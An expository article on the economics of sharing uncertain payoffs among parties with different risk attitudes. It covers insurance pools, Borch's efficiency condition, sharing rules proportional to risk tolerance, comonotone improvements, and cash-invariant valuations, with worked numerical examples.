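# Sharing risk between parties with different utilities: efficient divisions and the mechanisms that reach them

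## The problem of dividing an uncertain payoff

Risk sharing is the division of an uncertain payoff or loss among two or more parties. Business partners share uncertain profits, and insurers share the cost of a hurricane. The parties usually cannot change the total, which depends on chance, but they can choose how to divide it. Since people and firms differ in how well they can tolerate a bad outcome, some divisions leave everyone better off than others do. The economic theory of risk sharing describes these better divisions. A neighbouring field, mechanism design, studies procedures that might lead self-interested parties to one.

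The best-known cases come from insurance. A group of insurers can pass some of its risks to outside markets but must share the rest internally, and these often include large catastrophe losses (Ogaku 2025, *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*). According to the legal publisher i-law, Lloyd's of London runs and regulates a marketplace in which members insure on their own account, through groups called syndicates, and does not itself insure anything. Until 1994 every member was an individual, called a "Name", who had unlimited personal liability for a share of each risk that an agent underwrote on the Name's behalf (i-law, *Professional Negligence and Liability*).

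Shipowners have a comparable arrangement. They insure their liabilities to other people through mutual associations called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, and twelve of these clubs share their large claims under a Pooling Agreement. According to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), the club that insured the ship pays the first USD 10 million of a claim, the pool pays the next USD 90 million, and a jointly bought reinsurance programme starts at USD 100 million. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) gives its share of the pool as 7.63 per cent. On a USD 30 million claim against another club, the pool would pay USD 20 million, of which West would pay about USD 1.5 million.

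A club's contribution depends on its tonnage, premium income and loss record, according to *An Eye on P&I 5*, a podcast by the insurance broker Marsh. None of these directly measures how well a club can bear a loss, though a bigger club can presumably bear more, so a formula based on them may not divide the risk as well as it could.

### What a risk is worth to its holder

Suppose a poor man holds a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats, so it pays 10,000 on average. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954, translated from a Latin paper of 1738), Bernoulli argued that the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. The odds are the same for both men, so the ticket's value must depend on who holds it. Bernoulli reasoned that an extra ducat matters less to someone who already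 has many.

Economists now express this idea through expected utility. They assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. A party then prefers the option with the highest total. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella.

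People often do not choose in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. Much of the theory of risk sharing still adopts expected utility as an account of what a consistent party would want. A second difficulty arises when there are two parties. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so doubling all the walker's utilities would leave the advice unchanged. Ten units of Alice's utility therefore have no fixed equivalent in units of Bob's, and simply adding the two together means little.

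When the outcomes are sums of money, utility is a function u(x) of the amount x. If each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, u is *concave*. A party with concave utility is *risk averse*, meaning it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Bernoulli took u to be a logarithm and worked out what a fair bet costs such a party. A player who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 on a coin toss will end with 50 or 150. That prospect is worth as much to the player as a sure √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so the bet costs the player about 13 ducats. The same bet costs a player who owns 200 ducats only a little more than 6.

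The 87 ducats are a *certainty equivalent*: the sure sum that a party values exactly as much as a given risky payoff. For a risky payoff Y, it is the amount CE(Y) that satisfies

u(CE(Y)) = E[u(Y)],

where E stands for the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Insurers deal in such sums every day. As Borch, in *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties*, observed, a company that names the lowest price at which it will take on a portfolio of risks must think that the sure payment just balances the uncertain claims.

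Parties can gain from trading risk because their certainty equivalents differ. Bernoulli described a Petersburg merchant waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles in a season when five ships in a hundred sink. The average loss is 500 rubles, and insurance costs 800. By Bernoulli's calculation, the merchant should buy the insurance if the rest of his fortune is below 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than 14,243 rubles should sell it at that price. A poor enough merchant and a rich enough insurer therefore both gain from the contract, even though the merchant pays 300 rubles more than the average loss.

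How risk averse a party is can be put into a single number, its *risk tolerance*:

t = −u′(x) / u″(x).

Here u′ is the slope of the utility curve at x and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. A curve that flattens quickly gives a small t. Risk tolerance is the inverse of absolute risk aversion, the central quantity in Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013). Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, relays a more concrete interpretation, in which a party's risk tolerance is roughly the amount r at which it is indifferent to an even chance of winning r or losing half of r. Someone with a risk tolerance of 30 would just about agree to toss a coin for a gain of 30 or a loss of 15.

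Parties differ a great deal in their risk tolerance. Smith cites a survey of people aged 51 to 61 in which the median was about one seventh of a person's wealth. The tenth percentile was one twenty-fifth, and the ninetieth was a little over half.

### A venture with two owners

The following example is illustrative, with figures that come from arithmetic on assumed utilities and not from data. A and B own a venture that will pay 0 or 100, each with probability one half. Both have exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−x/t). This form is convenient because its risk tolerance is the same number t at every level of wealth. A's risk tolerance is 30 and B's is 10. Putting exponential utility into the definition of the certainty equivalent and solving gives

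CE(Y) = −t log E[exp(−Y/t)],

with the natural logarithm.

Under an equal split, A receives 0 or 50, so the average inside the logarithm is ½(1 + exp(−50/30)) = 0.594, and A's certainty equivalent is −30 × log 0.594 = 15.60. B's average is ½(1 + exp(−5)) = 0.503, and B's certainty equivalent is 6.86. The table adds two other divisions, and its last column sums the unrounded figures.

| Division (A's share first) | A's certainty equivalent | B's certainty equivalent | Sum |
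|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 15.60 | 6.86 | 22.47 |
| 75/25 | 18.43 | 6.14 | 24.57 |
| 100/0 | 19.74 | 0 | 19.74 |

The venture pays 50 on average in every row, so its combined value to the parties varies only with how much they lose because they dislike risk. Moving from 100/0 to 75/25 raises that combined value by 4.83. B's column explains most of this. A quarter of the venture is worth 6.14 to B, half is worth 6.86, and all of it would be worth only 6.93. B is so worried about the even chance of getting nothing that a larger prize in the good case adds little value for B. A, who can tolerate more risk, values the same extra share more highly.

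For small risks, Smith explains, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2t. This common shortcut would have been badly wrong for B. Half of the venture has mean 25 and variance 625, so the shortcut gives a tolerable 14.58 for A but −6.25 for B, which implies that B would pay to get rid of a prospect that cannot lose money. The approximation is good only when the stake is small relative to the risk tolerance, and catastrophe losses are seldom that small.

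Each row of the table is a simple *sharing rule*, a rule that sets what each party receives for every possible size of the total payoff. Fixed percentages are one kind, but the owners of a venture with many possible outcomes might instead agree that B receives the first 20 of the payoff and A receives the rest. Borch similarly described reinsurance treaties between two companies as a function that sets what one company pays and leaves the rest to the other. In one of Borch's examples, the second company pays whatever part of the first company's claims exceeds a limit.

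The parties can also make a *transfer*, a sure payment from one to the other in addition to the division of the risk. Suppose they agree on 75/25 and A pays B 1 whatever happens. B then receives 1 if the venture fails and 26 if it succeeds. With exponential utility, adding a sure amount c to a payoff raises its certainty equivalent by exactly c, because the factor exp(−c/t) comes out of the average and the logarithm turns it back into c. Ogaku calls this property *cash invariance*, and a valuation that has it is a cash-invariant utility. The transfer therefore takes A from 18.43 to 17.43 and B from 6.14 to 7.14. Certainty equivalents are amounts of money, which the parties can pass to each other, so the sums in the table are meaningful in a way that sums of raw utilities would not be.

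The same calculations apply to an uncertain loss. If A and B owe 0 or 100 with equal chance, they are in the same position as if they owned the venture and also owed a sure 100. If A bears three quarters of the loss, A's certainty equivalent is 18.43 − 75 = −56.57 and B's is 6.14 − 25 = −18.86. Their total is 100 lower than before, as it is for every other division, so the ranking of divisions does not change.

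### Efficiency, choice and procedure

A division is *Pareto efficient* when no other feasible division makes one party better off and none worse off. If A and B may only pick a row of the table, the equal split is efficient, because a move to 75/25 would leave B 0.72 worse off. If they may also make transfers, the equal split is no longer efficient, because with 75/25 and a payment of 1 to B, A has 17.43 instead of 15.60 and B has 7.14 instead of 6.86. With transfers allowed, which divisions are efficient depends on the parties' utilities and, if they disagree about the odds, on the probabilities that each assigns. In this example both put the chance of success at one half, and the efficient division is 75/25, which gives A and B the largest total of any division.

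Efficiency does not settle how much A should pay. If the parties move from the equal split to 75/25, any transfer from A to B between 0.72 and 2.82 leaves neither worse off, and all these outcomes are efficient. The move creates a gain of 2.10, and the transfer determines how they divide it, so A and B have directly opposed interests here. Borch met the same difficulty with two insurance companies, where rational cooperation narrows the possible treaties to a set, but choosing one requires some further principle.

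A and B must still reach the efficient division themselves, because no third party knows their risk tolerances and can impose it. B also has a reason to exaggerate the loss from giving up a quarter of the venture. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) showed that an ordinary market, in which every participant takes the price of risk as given, will not in general reach a Pareto efficient state, and concluded that the participants must negotiate.

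A *mechanism* is a set of rules that determines who may do what in such a negotiation, in which order, and what division and transfers result. Depending on the mechanism, the parties may post prices or report their utilities. Economists predict what self-interested parties will do under given rules by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy.

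In a simple mechanism, A proposes the 75/25 division together with a transfer to B, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, they keep the equal split. Both know all the figures above. Suppose B plans to refuse any transfer below 2.5. If A believes this, A's best reply is to offer 2.5, which leaves A with 15.93, more than the 15.60 from the equal split. B's plan is also a best reply to that offer, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. But B's threat is not credible, because if A offered 1 instead, B would get 7.14 by accepting and only 6.86 by refusing, and so would accept.

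A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes empty threats of this kind. It requires the strategies to be best replies to each other after every history of play, including histories the players don't expect. The only such outcome here is that A offers 0.72, the least B will accept, and keeps the whole gain of 2.10. If B made the proposal instead, B would ask for 2.82 and get the whole gain.

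## Which divisions of risk are Pareto efficient

Of the three divisions in the table, A and B did best with 75/25, but a division not in the table might be better, such as 80/20 or a rule that gives B the first 20 of the payoff and A the rest. A general test for efficiency compares states of the world, each of which is one complete way chance may turn out. The test is whether both parties would still want to trade some payoff in one state for some in another.

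### Borch's condition

The venture has two equally likely states, failure and success. A party's *marginal utility*, u′(x), measures how much one more unit of money would add to its utility when it has x. With exponential utility, it is proportional to exp(−x/t). Under the equal split, A has 0 after failure and 50 after success, so a unit after success is worth exp(−50/30) = 0.189 times as much to A as a unit after failure. For B the figure is exp(−50/10) = 0.0067. A would therefore give up a small amount after failure in return for anything more than 5.3 times as much after success, and B would pay up to 148 times as much after success to receive that amount after failure. Any ratio between 5.3 and 148 would make both better off, so the equal split is not Pareto efficient.

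Under the 75/25 split, A has 75 after success and 30 after failure, while B has 25 and 10. Each has 2.5 times as much after success as after failure, so a unit after success is worth 0.082 units after failure to both of them, and they can't both gain by trading.

With any number of states, two parties run out of useful trades when the ratio of their marginal utilities is the same in every state. Put differently, there must be two positive numbers k₁ and k₂ for which

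k₁u₁′(y₁) = k₂u₂′(y₂) in every state,

where y₁ and y₂ are the amounts that the parties receive in that state. Economists call this Borch's condition. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, dated the explicit proof to the 1962 paper on reinsurance markets, but added that earlier work by Kenneth Arrow really contained the result.

The trading argument shows that an efficient division must meet Borch's condition. Meeting the condition is also enough to make a division efficient. A division that maximises k₁E[u₁(y₁)] + k₂E[u₂(y₂)], with k₁ and k₂ as weights, must be efficient, because any change that helped one party and hurt neither would raise the sum. Hara (2007), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, maximises this sum one state at a time, dividing the total x in each state so that k₁u₁(y₁) + k₂u₂(x − y₁) is as large as possible. With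 concave utilities, this expression is largest where its slope is zero, which is Borch's condition.

Each pair of weights gives one efficient division. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989) explains that varying the weights traces out all the efficient divisions, which form the *Pareto frontier*. Efficiency does not determine which weights to use, just as it did not determine the transfer between A and B.

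The probability of a state multiplies both parties' marginal utilities in that state, so it cancels out of the condition if the parties agree on it. A and B should keep to 75/25 even if the venture has a nine in ten chance of success.

### Only the total matters

Suppose two states have the same total. If y₁ were higher in one of them, y₂ would have to be lower there, so k₁u₁′(y₁) would be smaller and k₂u₂′(y₂) larger. The two could not then be equal in both states. Each party must therefore receive the same amount in both, so its payoff depends only on the total. This is the *mutuality principle*. If two shopkeepers share their risks efficiently and one shop burns down, each ends up with the same amount whichever shop it was, as long as the loss is the same. Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, relates the principle to the economic effects of pandemics.

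The shipowners' pool does not follow this principle fully, because the club that insured the ship pays the first part of each claim itself. This may be sensible, since a club that passed on all its losses would have less reason to monitor how its members run their ships. Borch's condition does not account for such behaviour. Pratt and Zeckhauser give three common reasons why parties leave some of their wealth out of a sharing agreement: they may disagree about its prospects, they may be able to influence it, or nobody may be able to verify it.

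Borch's condition can still apply to the risk the parties do share. If a party's outside wealth w is independent of that risk, we replace u(x) with U(x) = E[u(w + x)], the party's average utility over the possible values of w, and apply the condition to U. The mutuality principle then holds only for the shared total.

A similar argument applies to states with different totals. If the total rises, at least one party must receive more, which lowers its marginal utility. Efficiency requires the other party's marginal utility to fall in proportion, so that party must receive more as well. Efficient divisions between risk-averse parties are therefore *comonotone*, meaning that the parties' payoffs rise and fall together.

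### Shares in proportion to risk tolerance

Borch's condition also determines how quickly each payoff rises. Write the payoffs as functions y₁(x) and y₂(x) of the total, and differentiate both sides of the condition:

k₁u₁″(y₁) y₁′(x) = k₂u₂″(y₂) y₂′(x).

Now divide each side by the same side of the original condition. Since risk tolerance is t = −u′/u″, this leaves

y₁′(x)/t₁ = y₂′(x)/t₂.

The parties divide every extra unit completely, so y₁′(x) and y₂′(x) add up to one, and therefore

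y₁′(x) = t₁/(t₁ + t₂).

In an efficient division, each party's share of the next unit of the group's payoff equals its risk tolerance divided by the group's total tolerance. Robert Wilson derived this rule in 1968 for syndicates, which are groups of any size that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. If one member is risk neutral, caring only about the average payoff, its tolerance is infinite and, as Borch points out, it should carry all the risk.

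We can also treat the group as one person whose utility for a total x is the largest weighted sum of utilities that the members can get from x. The group's marginal utility is then the common value in Borch's condition, k₁u₁′(y₁(x)), and differentiating it again shows that the group's risk tolerance is t₁ + t₂. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, had already shown for a special case that a group acts like an individual whose attitude to risk combines those of its members.

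A and B together have a tolerance of 40. An individual with exponential utility and that tolerance would value the venture at

−40 log(½(1 + exp(−100/40))) = 24.57,

which is the sum of A's and B's certainty equivalents under 75/25. So if someone offered them the venture for 22, A would refuse to buy it alone, because it is worth 19.74 to A, and B would refuse too, at 6.93. Together they should buy it, and they would be 2.57 better off.

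They might not manage this if their shares were fixed in advance, like those of a company's owners, a case Smith analysed. An owner with tolerance t and a share s of the company wants it to act as if its tolerance were t/s. With equal shares, A would want the company to have a tolerance of 60, and B would want 20. Smith assumed only that the company prefers one risk to another when some owner does and none objects, and that it is indifferent when every owner is. These assumptions imply only that the company's tolerance lies between the smallest and largest of these ratios.

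If A and B pay 11 each for equal shares of the venture, A gains 4.60 and B loses 4.14, so they disagree about whether to buy it. If they split it 75/25 instead, the ratio of risk tolerance to share, t/s, is 40 for both (30/0.75 and 10/0.25), and they agree. This ratio also becomes very large when each owner has a tiny share, which is why Smith concluded that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should accept much more risk than decision analysts usually advise. Smith quotes a rule of thumb that sets a company's risk tolerance at about a fifth of its market value.

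### When fixed percentages are efficient

A's tolerance is 30 and B's is 10 however much money they have, so A's share of the next unit is always 30/40. That is why exponential utilities lead to fixed shares. Taking logarithms of Borch's condition gives the whole rule:

y_A = 0.75x + 7.5 log(k_A/3k_B).

The weights appear only in the last term, which is a sure transfer. If k_A is three times k_B, the transfer is zero. Doubling k_A from there gives A an extra 5.20 in every state but does not change the 75/25 division of the risk. A and B can therefore agree on how to divide the risk before they agree on the transfer.

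When two parties both have logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/y, where y is the amount a party receives, so Borch's condition becomes k₁/y₁ = k₂/y₂. Each party therefore receives a fixed percentage of the total, which depends on the weights. A 50/50 split and a 90/10 split are both efficient. The parties cannot decide how to share the risk separately from who gets more, because the percentages determine both.

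Both pairs belong to a wider class. Suppose that each party's risk tolerance is a straight-line function of its money,

tᵢ(y) = aᵢ + by,

with the same slope b for everyone, although the aᵢ may differ. Economists call such utilities HARA, for *hyperbolic absolute risk aversion*. A slope of 0 gives exponential utility, a slope of 1 gives logarithmic utility, and other positive slopes give powers. Pratt and Zeckhauser list what follows for a group of this kind. Every efficient rule consists of fixed percentages and fixed side payments, and the group's tolerance is bx plus the sum of the aᵢ. The members can also share several risks one at a time without losing anything.

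Borch noted that companies whose utilities lead to linear sharing rules could reach an efficient division through proportional reinsurance, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of every claim. But other types of reinsurance are also widely used, and Borch saw this as a reason to study utilities that do not lead to linear rules.

Little can be inferred about the parties' utilities from a linear sharing rule. Two partners with the same utility function, whatever its shape, will split everything equally if their weights are equal. Hara shows that any fixed percentages can be efficient for parties whose *relative risk aversion*, y/t(y), rises with wealth, and also for parties whose relative risk aversion falls. Friend and Blume found in 1975 that the fraction of wealth households put into risky assets depended little on how rich they were, and concluded that it was reasonable to assume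 constant relative risk aversion. Hara criticises this inference because efficient sharing with fixed percentages could produce the same pattern even if relative risk aversion were not constant.

*Efficient Risk Sharing* (Pratt, 2000) shows that all the efficient rules are linear in a HARA group with a common slope. Any other group can have at most one linear efficient rule, apart from some periodic variants of HARA that have more. If one of the two partners with identical utilities received a larger weight, for example, their efficient rule would usually no longer be linear. Borch's statement that sharing rules are linear only if the utilities belong to the HARA class seems to contradict Hara, but the two differ in how many rules have to be linear.

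### A rule that bends

Suppose now that the first party has utility log y and the second has −1/y. The first party's risk tolerance equals all its money, while the second's is half its money, because its relative risk aversion is constant at 2. Borch's condition is k₁/y₁ = k₂/y₂², or y₁ = (k₁/k₂)y₂². If k₁/k₂ is, for illustration, 0.1, the rule is y₁ = 0.1y₂².

| Total | Log party receives | Other party receives | Log party's share of the total | Log party's share of the next unit |
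|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 120 | 90 | 30 | 3/4 | 6/7 |

The more cautious party receives most of a small total and little of any increase beyond it. No fixed percentage with a side payment can reproduce this division, so a simple partnership contract would be inefficient. The last column comes from the tolerance rule. At a total of 20, the log party's tolerance is 10 and the other party's is 5, so the log party should receive two thirds of the next unit.

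The log party's sharing rule curves upwards because its risk tolerance grows faster with its money than the other party's does. In *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, Hara and Kuzmics (2004) study how the curvature of a party's rule relates to the slope of its risk tolerance.

Borch worked out a case closer to insurance. One person has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 1. The other has utility log(c + y), where y is this second person's gain (negative for a loss) and c is the most they could lose. As losses grow, the second person's tolerance, c + y, shrinks towards zero, so the first person takes on nearly all of each further loss. This resembles a stop-loss contract, in which a reinsurer pays all claims above some limit. Contracts that cap one party's losses can therefore be close to efficient for ordinary risk-averse parties.

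The results above concern a risk that the parties share once. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (Bolton and Harris, 2013) considers two investors with different levels of constant relative risk aversion who continuously share the returns of a venture until it ends. Each gain or loss changes their wealth, and therefore how much risk each can bear later. If a risk-neutral investor fully insured the other in every period, the insurer would be certain to go bankrupt eventually, and the insurance would end.

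Looking ahead therefore changes the best shares. Bolton and Harris found that the less risk-averse investor should take on less risk than the one-period rule prescribes if both investors have relative risk aversion below 2, and more if both are above 2. Their formulas are approximations for investors who look only a little way ahead, but they suggest that parties who share risk repeatedly should not simply apply the tolerance rule separately each time.

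### Improving a division without knowing the utilities

Applying Borch's condition requires the parties' utility functions, which outsiders hardly ever know. Landsberger and Meilijson (1994) showed in *Co-monotone allocations* that for any division that is not comonotone, one can construct a comonotone division that every risk-averse party likes at least as much, whatever its utility function.

Their example is a man who owns a house worth 10 dollars, 1 dollar in cash, and some stock that pays 2 dollars or nothing with equal chance. He has a one in ten chance of losing the house, and he pays the average loss, 1 dollar, for full insurance. The table shows what he and the insurer have after he buys the insurance, and then what they have under the improved version.

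| State (probability) | Total | Owner | Insurer | Owner, improved | Insurer, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock pays, house intact (45%) | 13 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Stock fails, house intact (45%) | 11 | 10 | 1 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Stock pays, house lost (5%) | 3 | 12 | −9 | 10.2 | −7.2 |
| Stock fails, house lost (5%) | 1 | 10 | −9 | 10 | −9 |

Full insurance is not comonotone, because the owner's wealth rises from 10 to 12 when the total falls from 11 to 3. In the improved contract, the owner gives up 1.8 dollars in the third state and receives 0.2 in the second, which is nine times as likely, so both sides' averages stay the same. The owner now has 10.2 in both states, and the insurer's results in those states are closer together, so any risk-averse owner and insurer would accept the change.

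Home insurers do not usually pay less to customers whose stocks have done well. One explanation is that insurers cannot easily check a customer's other wealth. Pratt and Zeckhauser gave this difficulty as one reason for leaving wealth out of an agreement.

The first step of the general proof is to replace each party's payoff with its average over the states that have the same total. The averages still add up to the total, and a risk-averse party prefers its average to a payoff that varies around it. The second step is to find a party that receives more from a smaller total than from a larger one, and to shift money as in the house example until the reversal disappears. With m possible totals, this takes at most m(m − 1)/2 shifts.

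Carlier, Dana and Galichon (2009), in *Pareto efficiency for the concave order and multivariate comonotonicity*, proved a sharper version for any number of parties, in which at least one party is strictly better off. The argument does not depend on expected utility. Ludkovski and Rüschendorf (2008), in *On comonotonicity of Pareto optimal risk sharing*, extended it to other measures of risk, provided they rank the less spread-out of two payoffs with the same average as better.

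The method cannot find the best division for a particular group. An equal split of the venture is already comonotone, so no change to it would please all possible risk-averse owners, even though A and B both prefer a 75/25 split with a suitable transfer. Hara proved that any set of smoothly increasing sharing rules is efficient for some set of risk-averse parties, provided that each party's payoff grows without limit as the total does and falls to zero when the total does. Someone who sees what people receive but knows nothing about their utilities can therefore test only whether the payoffs are comonotone. According to Carlier and colleagues, field data usually fail even this test.

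### Parties that like risk

So far every party has been risk averse. If a party likes risk, its utility curve gets steeper as it receives more money, and Borch's condition can hold at an inefficient division. For example, if two parties with utility x² each hold half of a sure 100, their marginal utilities are equal, so the condition holds with equal weights, and each has a utility of 2,500. If they toss a coin for the whole 100 instead, each has an expected utility of 5,000, the same as from a sure 70.7. Their certainty equivalents then add up to 141, which is more than the 100 being divided.

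*Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2025) works out what efficient sharing means for such parties, using two extra assumptions. The first is a limit on losses, for instance that nobody can end up with less than zero. Without a limit, two parties who like risk could always gain from a larger bet, so no division would be efficient. The second is access to a lottery unrelated to the shared payoff, such as a coin toss. Without a lottery, parties sharing a sure 100 have nothing to bet on, so any move away from the equal split only transfers money from one party to the other.

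Under both assumptions, they proved a counterpart of the comonotone improvement theorem for parties who like risk. Any division in which nobody receives less than zero can be replaced with a lottery for the whole payoff, in which each party's chance of winning equals the fraction it would have received. Each party's average stays the same and its risk increases, so risk lovers prefer the lottery. Their efficient divisions are therefore winner-take-all. In an efficient division for a mixed group, the risk-averse members' payoffs are comonotone with each other, and at most one risk lover gets anything in each outcome.

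One example combines the two patterns. The total lies between 0 and 2. If it is at most 5/9, the risk-averse members share it equally and the risk lovers get nothing. If it is larger, one risk lover takes everything.

This may matter for insurance. Lauzier and colleagues cite many studies in which people, including managers and professional investors, seek risk, and they report that risk seeking is the most common attitude towards losses. In a 2021 experiment they describe, subjects preferred to share risks when they stood to gain but to gamble when they stood to lose. If insurers behaved this way, which most of the theory assumes they do not, a pool that spread every large loss evenly could be the wrong arrangement for them.

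### Which risk should the group take?

Risk-averse parties gain nothing from a lottery that only redistributes a given total among them, but it can help them when they must also choose which risk to take. Pratt and Zeckhauser introduce this problem with three oil companies that may buy a lease together, and ask whether the companies must agree on how to divide the costs and revenues before they decide to buy.

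If all three have HARA utilities with the same slope, the group's utility function is the same for every efficient division, so the group ranks all risks the same way no matter who gets the larger share. For A and B, the venture is worth 24.57 whatever the transfer.

The log party and its more cautious partner have no such common ranking. A venture that pays them 7.5 or 120 with equal chance would be worth a sure √(7.5 × 120) = 30 if the log party received everything, but only 14.1 if the partner did. Under the rule y₁ = 0.1y₂², the log party's 2.5 or 90 is worth a sure 15 and the partner's 5 or 30 is worth 8.57, for a total of 23.57. If they could have a sure 20 instead, they should take the venture when the division strongly favours the log party and the sure 20 when it strongly favours the partner, so they cannot choose between the two without also settling the division.

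Here a coin toss can make both parties better off. Suppose the log party has a sure 15 and the partner a sure 8.60, and they can exchange the combined 23.60 for the venture. They should refuse, because any division of the venture that is worth 15 to the log party is worth at most 8.57 to the partner.

Now suppose the parties toss a coin to decide whether to make the exchange. If they keep their money, they redivide it so that the log party has 14.10 and the partner 9.50. If they take the venture, they share it by the rule y₁ = y₂²/8, which gives the log party more than the earlier rule did. The whole plan is worth 15.05 to the log party and 8.71 to the partner, so both gain. They gain because the venture suits the log party better, and the toss lets them give that party more of it and compensate the partner with safe money.

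Pratt and Zeckhauser compare this to a couple in which one partner wants to play tennis in the Bahamas and the other wants to shop in Paris. Each would rather stay at home than go on the other's holiday, yet both may agree to toss a coin between the two. They proved that, from almost every starting position, every group whose utilities are not all HARA with a common slope will accept some gamble between risks even though it would reject each risk on its own.

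Such behaviour would look irrational in an individual, but a group can behave this way even when every member is rational, so a consortium that seems to choose erratically may still be choosing efficiently. Some properties carry over from the members to the group. If all the members are risk averse, the group prefers receiving a gamble's expected value for certain to taking the gamble. If all the members become less risk averse as they get richer, a gamble that is acceptable to the group stays acceptable when any member's wealth increases.

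The theorem does not measure how much a group loses by ignoring these lotteries. In the example, the gains are about 0.3 per cent for the log party and 1.3 per cent for the partner, and a real group might well spend more than that on working out the plan. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledged that people's actual preferences, or groups' procedures, may make such cases rare.

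## Choosing one efficient division: sums, markets and bargaining

Under Borch's condition, A and B can settle on the 75/25 split first and then negotiate a sure payment. Whether another group can separate these two questions depends on whether its members' valuations are cash invariant.

### When efficiency means the largest sum

A cash-invariant valuation U satisfies, for any payoff Y and sure amount c,

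U(Y + c) = U(Y) + c.

If every party has such a valuation and the parties can make any sure payments to each other, a division is Pareto efficient exactly when it is *welfare-maximising*, meaning it gives the largest possible sum of the parties' valuations. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2007) proved this for two parties in *Optimal risk sharing for law invariant monetary utility functions*, and Ogaku proves it for any number.

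Half of the proof repeats the earlier argument for weighted sums. A change that helped one party and hurt nobody would increase the sum, which is impossible because the sum is already at its maximum.

For the other half, suppose that n parties have agreed on the payoffs y₁, …, yₙ, and that some other division z₁, …, zₙ of the same total has a sum that is larger by s. Let them switch to the second division and give each party i the sure amount

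cᵢ = Uᵢ(yᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ) + s/n.

Summed over all parties, the first two terms equal −s and the last equals s, so the payments sum to zero and the group needs no outside money. By cash invariance, party i now has Uᵢ(zᵢ) + cᵢ = Uᵢ(yᵢ) + s/n. Everyone has gained s/n, so the original division was not efficient.

The equal split of the venture is worth 2.10 less in total than the 75/25 split. Under the recipe, A and B move to the 75/25 split and A pays B 1.77, leaving each 1.05 better off than under the equal split.

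The full proofs by Jouini and colleagues and by Ogaku use a longer argument, which shows why the weights on the parties' valuations must be equal. If the valuations are concave, every efficient division maximises some weighted sum of them. Suppose the weights were 2 and 1. Moving one sure unit of money from the second party to the first would raise the weighted sum by 1, and the parties could repeat the move forever, so the sum would have no maximum. Only equal weights avoid this. The weights in Borch's condition can still differ, because they apply to the parties' raw utilities rather than their certainty equivalents.

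Mathematicians call the largest possible sum the *sup-convolution* of the valuations:

(U₁ □ … □ Uₙ)(X) = sup [U₁(y₁) + … + Uₙ(yₙ)],

where the payoffs range over all divisions of the total X. The symbol "sup" stands for the least upper bound, which exists even if no division quite reaches it. As a function of X, the sup-convolution is the valuation of the group as a whole, and it does not depend on who owned what at the start.

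For A and B, the sup-convolution is 24.57. A 70/30 split gives them 24.46 and an 80/20 split 24.44, but checking a few neighbours does not rule out some cleverer rule. An inequality that Ogaku uses in a related example does. If A receives y_A and B receives y_B, then

exp(−X/40) = [exp(−y_A/30)]^(3/4) × [exp(−y_B/10)]^(1/4).

Hölder's inequality states that the average of such a product is never more than the product of the separate averages, raised to the same powers. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −40, which reverses the inequality, gives

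CE_A(y_A) + CE_B(y_B) ≤ −40 log E[exp(−X/40)] = 24.57.

The two sides are equal only if y_A/30 and y_B/10 differ by a constant, which means that A takes 75% of the total and B takes 25%, with or without a fixed transfer. Every other rule gives the pair less. Among the efficient divisions, A loses one unit for each unit B gains.

### Which valuations are cash invariant

Filipović and Kupper (2008) note in *Equilibrium Prices for Monetary Utility Functions* that the only expected-utility maximisers with cash-invariant preferences are those who have exponential utility or are risk neutral. Bernoulli's merchant has logarithmic utility, so his preferences are not cash-invariant.

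Ludkovski and Young (2008), in *Optimal Risk Sharing under Distorted Probabilities*, defend cash invariance by arguing that a fixed payment should not change anyone's attitude to risk, "at least within a reasonable range". If someone gave another 100 ducats to Bernoulli's player who owned 100 and staked 50, the value of the player's prospect would rise by 107, from 86.6 to 193.6, whereas cash invariance implies a rise of exactly 100. Cash invariance is a fair approximation only when the transfers are small compared with the parties' wealth.

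Many more cash-invariant valuations exist outside expected utility. Those that are also concave and never fall when the payoff rises are *convex risk measures* with the sign reversed. Regulators and banks use such measures. A well-known one is average value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst outcomes, say the worst 5 per cent.

Jouini and colleagues worked out how a party with this valuation should share risk with a party that has exponential utility. The first party should take all losses beyond some threshold, and the second should keep everything else. Although the first party is concerned only with bad outcomes, it should take the worst of them because it counts every further unit of loss in the tail equally, while the exponential party minds each one more than the last.

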